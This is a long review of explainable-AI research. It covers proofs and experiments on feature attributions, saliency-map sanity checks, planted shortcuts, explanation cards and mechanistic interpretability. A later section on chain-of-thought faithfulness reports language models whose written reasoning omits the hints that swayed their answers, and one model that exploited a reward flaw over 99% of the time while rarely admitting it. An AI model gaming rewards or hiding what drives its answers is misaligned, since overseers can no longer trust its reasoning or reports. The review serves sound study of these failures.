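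This requires a baseline with some weight outside the applicant's neighbourhood and a sufficiently flexible type of model. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and attribution methods generally describe linear models correctly. The construction places no limit on the model's outputs far from the applicant, so it suits a raw score better than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1.

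Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with income near the applicant, and applies a rule to turn the attribution into an answer. The rule's specificity is the probability of answering "rising" when the output rises, and its sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" when it falls, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, a total of 1.

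If a rule uses a complete and linear attribution to classify a model as rising or falling, its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Some rising model and some falling model always have identical attributions, so the rule must label both "falling" with the same probability, h. Its sensitivity is therefore at most h, and its specificity is at most 1 − h. The same proof applies to rules for deciding whether a model responds to an input at all, such as whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark.

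Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from cancer research. Ruishan Liu and colleagues used SHAP-style scores to judge which eligibility criteria for clinical trials affected patients' survival, and took scores near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid in general, but Liu and colleagues' conclusions about particular criteria may still be correct, because the inference may hold for their model.

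### Average cases and eight data sets

A worst-case theorem would matter little if the models it applies to were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They prove that, for a certain range of baselines and an applicant at x = 1, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if n is 2 and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.25a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31% of draws.

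They then tested networks trained on five data sets of tables (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three of images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each data set they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test examples. To find out how a network behaved near an example, they made 20 copies of the example, shifted one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them. Then they checked whether attributions could predict whether raising the input increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

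SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better, but only on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with the minimum value of each input, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance.

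These tests favour local methods because both questions concern small changes to the input. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, which seldom matters much to the whole picture, so the results are weaker evidence about explanations that highlight larger regions. Still, the networks were trained in the ordinary way on real data and were not designed to defeat SHAP.

### Asking the model directly

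Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to skip the attribution. A user who wants to know whether a higher income would change the output can raise the income and run the model again. They prove that this works for any model whose output can't change too quickly, even though the same restriction does not rescue SHAP. Let L be the most the output can change per unit of input, δ the size of the change in the input, and ε the smallest change in output that counts. Running the model on n random inputs in the range never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with a probability of at least:

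1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in one input and a 1% change in output, 2ε / Lδ is 0.4, and five runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, require roughly 20,000 runs. A developer can easily do that many, but the method soon becomes impractical for larger groups of inputs unless the user knows more about how the model is built.

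Most applicants can't run the lender's model even once, let alone 20,000 times. They could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries such an audit needs when the lender might be giving misleading explanations. The results are discouraging for outsiders. Repeated queries are a good solution only for people who control the model or have free access to it, and most of the people whom explanations are supposed to protect have neither.

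### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and only questions about the model's behaviour near the applicant. Günther and colleagues ask how much anyone can learn about a model from the explanation of a single decision, and their approach also covers gradients and counterfactuals.

They begin with the set of all models the lender might be using, given what the recipient already knows. Learning the output for this applicant eliminates some of them, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. An explanation is informative if the set of models that remains is less complex than the set left by the output alone. By this definition, some faithful explanations are uninformative. For example, a lender could explain the output by restating it, which would be true but would not eliminate any more models.

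They measure a group's complexity by its ability to fit random labels, called Rademacher complexity. Each of n randomly drawn inputs is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the complexity is the average agreement between these labels and the outputs of the model in the group that fits them best. If outputs range from −1 to 1, a group that can match any set of labels has a complexity of 1. A group with only one model has a complexity of 0, because that model agrees with the coin tosses only by luck.

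If the recipient knows that the model is a weighted sum, the gradient and the applicant's output identify it exactly. The gradient contains all the weights, and the output then fixes the constant. If the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, the gradient still eliminates most candidates. But the remaining group is as complex as before, because it can fit random labels just as well. Given any set of random labels, one can take a model that fits them and bend it in a tiny region around the applicant until it has the right gradient there, without changing its outputs on the labelled inputs.

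Local bending does not work against SHAP, because SHAP scores depend on the model's behaviour over a much larger area. Günther and colleagues instead rely on interventional SHAP using only the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any number of random labels inside tiny regions where nobody has the applicant's exact income, debt or job tenure. The rest of the tree can then take whatever values produce the required scores.

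The same holds for models that add up one deep tree per input, even though SHAP recovers each tree's contribution to the output exactly in such models. A correct score for an income of $3,000 reveals nothing about an income of $3,001 if the tree's output can jump between the two.

Günther and colleagues also studied anchors, which are rules such as "applicants who earn over $4,000 and pay less than $500 on debts get the same decision", along with the percentage of cases for which the rule holds. Their main results are:

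| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| Interventional SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees, one per input | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds in under 100% of cases | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
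| Counterfactual from a local search | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the output at the counterfactual is also given |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous functions |

An explanation can be correct but uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in an input. Günther and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that nobody can tell how small the change has to be without knowing more about the model.

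Developers can make explanations informative again by disclosing that the model is simple or smooth, for example that it is a tree with at most five levels, or by providing explanations that hold over a region. The nearest possible counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant. An anchor that holds in 100% of cases gives a similar guarantee. For models with a limited slope, a gradient becomes informative if the developer adds a radius and a limit on how quickly the gradient changes within it.

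The definition is all-or-nothing, which makes the results look sharper than they are. Every real tree has limited depth, so SHAP is informative about every tree anyone has built, but perhaps only barely. The proof for a tree of depth 20 uses more than a million random inputs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, or say how smooth a model must be before its gradients are useful in practice. They also anticipate the objection that an explanation need only account for one decision, not reveal the model. They reply that all the practical methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so their results should reveal something about that behaviour. This reply is convincing for someone planning how to get a loan next time, because the plan depends on what the model does with inputs it has not yet received.

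### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns explanations that hold over a region into explanation cards that a lender could hand out. Each card contains an ordinary explanation, the range of cases in which it holds, and a plain account of what the recipient may conclude from it.

They imagine a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 or a higher income can't hurt, and that the advice still holds when she is two years older. She might also assume that people like her would get similar advice. The bank's counterfactual guarantees none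 of this. It establishes only that the model would approve a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of exactly $14,000, and a sufficiently irregular model could approve that person and refuse all similar applicants.

Their sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The lender refuses an applicant who has no savings and suggests saving 100 Deutsche Marks. The lender also promises that this will reverse the refusal as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans would not affect this, but a new job or more dependants might. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same refusal and advice.

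Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it comes with either a range for each input within which the new decision holds or a range of starting points from which the same change works. Knowing only that a further increase in some input can't hurt is not enough. A tiny range also satisfies the theorem, but the applicant can see on the card that it is tiny.

Their card for SHAP addresses a subtler mistake. A doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and SHAP gives a patient's age a score of −0.22. The doctor plots the age scores of similar patients, sees them rise with age, and concludes that the predicted risk would be higher if this patient were older. That follows only if the model is additive, a sum of one function per input. In other models, changing the age can also change the scores of other inputs. If ten more years raise the age score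 by 0.1 but lower the score for chest pain during exercise by 0.3, the predicted risk falls by 0.2. Günther and colleagues found a patient in real data for whom the plot rose with age but the predicted risk fell.

To catch such cases, the card's software takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, changes each one's age and records how the prediction changes. It draws the largest and smallest changes as two lines on the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. This is the same method of repeated queries, except that the provider runs the queries and passes on the results. Because the lines come from a limited number of patients, they are strong evidence about similar patients but not a guarantee.

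Nobody has yet shown that the cards help. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, including whether people make the mistakes the cards are designed to prevent. The cards also depend on an honest provider who can work out where an explanation holds. Working this out is easy for a decision tree, because each endpoint of the tree already corresponds to a range for every input. The hardness proofs of Barceló and colleagues suggest that it can be very difficult for neural networks, which need the cards more than decision trees do.

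## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

The proofs show that explanations can mislead people, but not how often this happens with networks that developers actually train. To measure that, researchers need models whose correct explanation they already know. One way to get them is to plant a cause, for instance by stamping a tag on every X-ray with a certain diagnosis, and then check whether the explanation highlights the tag. Another is to replace a model's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and check whether the explanation changes.

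### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the best-known tests that destroy what a network has learned. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a second image in which pixels with high scores are bright. The researchers took Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they drew the maps again and compared them with the originals. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should stop resembling the original as the weights are randomized.

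Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight whole regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map for random weights as for trained ones. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps, failed in the same way.

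Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing before training, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled a 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients maps after much of the network had become random, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with the usual black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero. A white digit on a black background therefore looks like a digit in the map even if the slopes are random.

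An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using any model, yet its output looks much like a Guided Backpropagation map. Someone who expects a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline could find either picture convincing.

Later work broadly confirmed the measurements. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to randomization. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the original methods as fully passing, and notes that some others produced maps that still looked alike even though their numerical scores changed.

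Researchers disagree more about what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures to the tasks. In a picture of a single digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, so correct maps of the trained and untrained networks could look the same.

They therefore designed two tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. In the other task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object came from a particular list. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the relevant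 object in both tasks. Maps of the untrained networks looked different.

Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on example maps, the kind of evidence the 2018 paper warned about, but they knew which part of each picture was relevant because they had built the pictures themselves. Their results show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the model for some tasks, so a blanket ban isn't justified. They agree that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. They also argue that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. For example, a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass, because the dots would change with the weights.

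Developers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in maps and reports that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomized. The maps therefore passed, but the classifier's own developers ran the test, and passing shows only that the maps depend on the model.

### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations can expose a network that relies on a shortcut (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They stamped a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. To confirm that it relied on the tag, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had put in other categories. They counted a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the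 pre-puberty category, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They repeated the experiment with other shortcuts (vertical stripes and a blurred background) and other images (knee X-rays and photographs of dogs).

If a network relies on the tag, the correct map for a tagged image highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured each map's similarity to this tag-only map on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 is a strong resemblance. They also compared maps from normal networks with the tag-only map. A good method should score low in this case because normal networks don't use the tag.

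| Task and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

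All four methods highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it. For dogs, plain gradients match the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the one that relies on it. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores in every row, as expected of a method that tends to highlight sharp edges whatever the network does.

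None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. They also gave little help to someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without it, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. On such images, Guided Backpropagation maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods' maps differed more, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, but an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the network for comparison.

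Adebayo and colleagues had more success with TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms, but detected the blur less reliably. The user also has to think of testing for hospital tags. The researchers conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, and a study of 200 people suggested the same. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing all types of explanation and argues, more hopefully, that some may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

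### Making sure the network uses the planted cause

Planting a cause doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier test that placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. They found that a network trained on these pictures could classify them accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

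They make a similar objection to the benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which found that some attribution methods are more likely than others to overrate unimportant features. The benchmark assumes that a network classifying backgrounds will also use a foreground object that correlates with the label, but the network may not need that object.

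To solve this problem, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned each photograph a new label by coin toss, and altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The birds now carry no information about the label, so a network can't expect to exceed 50% accuracy without using the alteration. The chance of guessing 190 of 200 test labels correctly is less than one in 10^43.

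Researchers trained 100 networks using five kinds of alteration to photographs: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall in the region that the alteration affects. This applies to unaltered photographs too, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

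None of the five methods tested came close to this consistently. SHAP did best. When the correct region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. Most methods were better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, so their maps could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer. As the networks came to rely more on the alteration during training, attribution rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, although auditors need the most help with small ones.

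Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They trained a network with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight when the network combines them. They chose attention because many researchers had read these weights as explanations. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. In a harder version, where only the articles in one half of the review mattered, one network did focus on the right articles, but this pattern disappeared when they retrained it.

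Rationale models, which are built to show their evidence rather than explained by a method applied afterwards, did much better. They first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the simple version of the task, they selected almost exactly the right articles, except for one model that could select very few words. In the harder version, they also selected articles that had no connection with the label. The classifier ignored these, but a reader would reasonably assume that they mattered.

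### Planted causes and natural ones

No one can run the same tests directly on a natural data set because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the shortcuts an auditor wants to find are unknown by definition. Planted causes also tend to be unusually simple. For example, a watermark has a clear boundary and is the only thing that predicts the label. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. A scanner might affect contrast and grain across the whole image, which would leave no one region for a map to highlight.

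The right answer becomes less definite as an experiment becomes more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, the networks could use both the bird and the alteration. If a share r of the labels is original and the network is nearly perfect, the alteration must receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit under the principles behind SHAP. With coin-toss labels, r is 0.5 and the alteration must receive all of the credit. With r at 0.8, anything from 70% to 100% is acceptable, and with no relabelling the range is 50% to 100%. Natural data sets are usually closer to the last case, but with many overlapping clues instead of two.

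A failure in these tests is therefore more informative than a success. If a method misses the only clue in an image, there is little reason to trust it in an image with dozens. But SHAP's good results with watermarks didn't carry over to other alterations of the same photographs, so they are unlikely to carry over to medical scans. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic data, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive but defends them as a way to test methods before use. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run in which developers add the kind of shortcut they fear to their own data and check that their chosen method finds it.

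### Disagreement between methods

When the right explanation isn't known, people may compare several explanation methods and hope that they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often they do. The researchers asked data scientists what they would count as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. Some measures compare which inputs each method ranks in the top few, while others compare the order of those inputs or the signs of their scores.

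The two attributions for the loan refusal, one for each baseline, show why several measures are necessary. Income and debt are the two most important features in both attributions, and each feature has the same sign in both, but the order of income and debt differs.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, on four data sets that covered tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed. Data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations mostly used ad hoc rules, such as picking a favourite method.

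Methods that use different baselines or neighbourhoods measure different things, so their explanations can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. Such disagreement shows that "which inputs mattered most?" is too vague to have one answer. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because methods can share a weakness. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, so both have the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Outsiders have a further reason for caution, because the supplier of an explanation can manipulate it.

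### From the model to the world

Many people use explanations to learn about the world rather than about a model, although "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% clearly drew conclusions about the data, such as that one factor has a positive effect on sales, and that another 15% used ambiguous language.

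To test such conclusions, they simulated 5,000 loan applicants and used a weighted sum of facts such as income and credit score to approve or refuse each one, so they knew the true effect of each fact. They then trained a neural network to predict the decisions, which it did with 86% accuracy, and used SHAP and LIME to explain its outputs for 100 applicants. SHAP was no better than random numbers at identifying whether a fact generally helped or hurt applicants, or at ranking the facts by importance, and LIME did better but still not well.

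SHAP did poorly because its score for an input can have the opposite sign to the input's weight. In a weighted sum, the score is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In the lender's four-parameter model, debt has a weight of −1.5 and the average debt payment is $500. Someone who pays $200 gets a score of +0.45 for debt, because having less debt than average helped them. Someone who pays exactly $500 gets zero. Both scores correctly measure the effect of differing from the average. But a researcher who reads the +0.45 as "debt improves your chances" has the effect backwards, and would make the same kind of mistake for roughly half of all applicants.

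Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. For the applicant with $200 in debt payments, 0.45 / −0.3 recovers the true weight of −1.5. In their simulation, this raised the correlation between the SHAP ranking and the true ranking from about 0 to about 0.6.

Some of the remaining errors come from the networks. Even when the network separated approved from refused applicants almost perfectly, neither SHAP nor the better-aligned LIME recovered the sign of every effect. Correlated inputs added to the errors. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have someone to cosign the loan, and a cosigner improved their chances of approval. A network can use the cosigner and make little use of marriage, so a faithful explanation gives marriage little weight even though marriage affects approval through the cosigner.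 SHAP and LIME almost never identified the direction of that effect.

Ragodos and colleagues also created 100 data sets with independent inputs, no noise and a linear rule, which should have been close to ideal conditions. With more than 20 inputs, LIME was right about the direction of an effect only about half the time. The divisor that repairs SHAP can't fix this, because LIME already tries to estimate slopes. Ragodos and colleagues recommend that researchers use explanations to suggest hypotheses and then test those hypotheses in other ways.

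*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that better models and better explanations wouldn't close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows how the phenomenon works. For instance, a model might predict storms perfectly from barometer readings, and a perfectly faithful explanation would be that the model relies on those readings, but it wouldn't follow that barometers cause storms.

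Oh and Jin accept that a reliable record can justify belief in a model's predictions, but they deny that it justifies a claim about the mechanism that produces the outcomes, even if the model is always right. A model can predict outcomes from correlations that play no part in producing them. A more detailed account of the network's internal circuits doesn't help, since it still describes only the network.

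They distinguish a strong reading of scientific explanations, on which the phenomenon actually works as the explanation describes, from a weak reading, on which it might. They argue that researchers can't justify the strong reading without evidence from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Even the weak reading needs some outside support, because otherwise researchers can't tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

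The argument is sound, but it covers only what reliability and faithfulness establish on their own. If an experimenter assigned the inputs at random, for example, a model's reliance on one of them could be good evidence of a causal effect, but that evidence would come partly from knowing how the experimenter collected the data. Few scientists would dispute this, but the business papers suggest that many forget it in practice.

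### Hints that language models don't mention

A language model can explain its own answers, and researchers can test these explanations by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning before each answer. In some prompts, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In others, the user suggested an answer.

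The models often followed the planted cue, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and their reasoning changed to support the cued answer. Without the cue, a model answered that it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen", since the phrase refers to the eighteen-yard box. When the cue pointed to "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase wasn't common in football. Turpin and colleagues checked 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

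In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long deliberations before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark by the user or an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both rates are well above one in 426, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

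Researchers trained a model in environments where a planted flaw let it earn rewards for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the environments its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning to look for cheating would have missed nearly all of it in those environments.

These tests are limited because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model needed several steps to extract the answer from a hint, those steps almost always appeared in its reasoning. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence about computations that a model can't do without it than about small influences that affect a choice. An auditor looking for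 a complicated plan has more reason to trust written reasoning than an applicant who wants to know whether their nationality affected a decision.

Planted hints also don't show how often models give misleading reasons for ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model usually didn't mention the hints in Anthropic's experiment, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Contradictory answers are also only one sign of unfaithful reasoning,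 and a model with a consistent bias would never give them.

### Reports about internal states

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the calculation they traced inside it. They had not planted the cause of this mismatch. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct, and the model had presumably learned to describe it from texts in which people explain addition, but it had learned to do the sum separately. The finding depends on the tracing method being right, and it concerns one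 kind of calculation in one model.

Other experiments have found that models can report accurately on themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists models' interpretation of themselves as one of six research orientations in mechanistic interpretability, and separately discusses how researchers should validate such reports. One way is to plant a known cause in a model and check whether the model reports it.

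Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights for each attribute. A model might learn to weight ceiling height heavily and floor area very little. The training examples contained only choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, the answers tracked the planted weights. Further training on accurate reporting improved the answers, and the improvement carried over to decisions outside that training.

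The weights were random, so the models couldn't have inferred them from what people usually prefer. This rules out the explanation that fits the addition case, that a model repeats a familiar human account. It doesn't prove that the models observe their own computation, since they might instead work through a few hypothetical choices and infer the weights from those. Even that inference would give a user correct information about what drives the decisions.

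Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access more directly in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same record of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on something besides the record. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

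In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey changed a model's internal activity himself, so he knew the correct answer when he asked the model about it. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never claimed to notice anything when he had injected nothing, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. In a second experiment, he put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, and the model normally said it was an accident. If he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for choosing it.

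## Experiments that take networks apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a model's computation in its weights and activations instead of relying on the model's own account. A complete analysis has four steps. First, researchers find features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, such as a curve in an image. Second, they find the circuit that connects the features behind a behaviour. Third, they intervene on the circuit, for instance by deleting part of it, and check that the behaviour changes. Fourth, they propose an algorithm and compare it with what the circuit does. Most studies complete only part of this process, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

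### A network that adds on a circle

All four steps have worked on small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind modern language models. They had trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12, so 100 + 50 = 37.

They found that the network represented numbers mainly as sines and cosines at a few frequencies. That amounts to placing the numbers around a circle, so that each one becomes an angle. The network then added the two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

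cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets the frequency. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so the right answer barely stands out. With k = 40, the same answer scores −0.61, but some other wrong answers come close to 1. Adding up the scores for several frequencies gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

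When Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies that their algorithm uses, the network failed at the task, but removing the other frequencies did little harm. This evidence makes their explanation one of the best supported for any neural network.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can learn to do the same sums differently. Some networks add the two numbers' angles on the circle, an algorithm the researchers called the clock. Others find the midpoint between the two numbers, which they called the pizza. The midpoint's direction is enough to work out the total, but when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Networks using the pizza algorithm therefore give weaker answers for such pairs, which lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. Small changes to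 the settings or the starting weights could determine which one a network learned, and some networks used both at once.

This limits the earlier explanation to the networks that Nanda and colleagues examined, but doesn't refute it. Some other networks give the right totals without adding angles.

### Many explanations of one small network

Different networks can use different algorithms and still have one correct explanation each. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single network has only one correct explanation. They trained a network with only 18 connections to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output.

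They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of these circuits by looking for ways to label its units as logic gates such as AND and OR.

The same unit can often take several labels. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit is an OR gate if activity above 0.3 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. Either label is acceptable if the labels of later units are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

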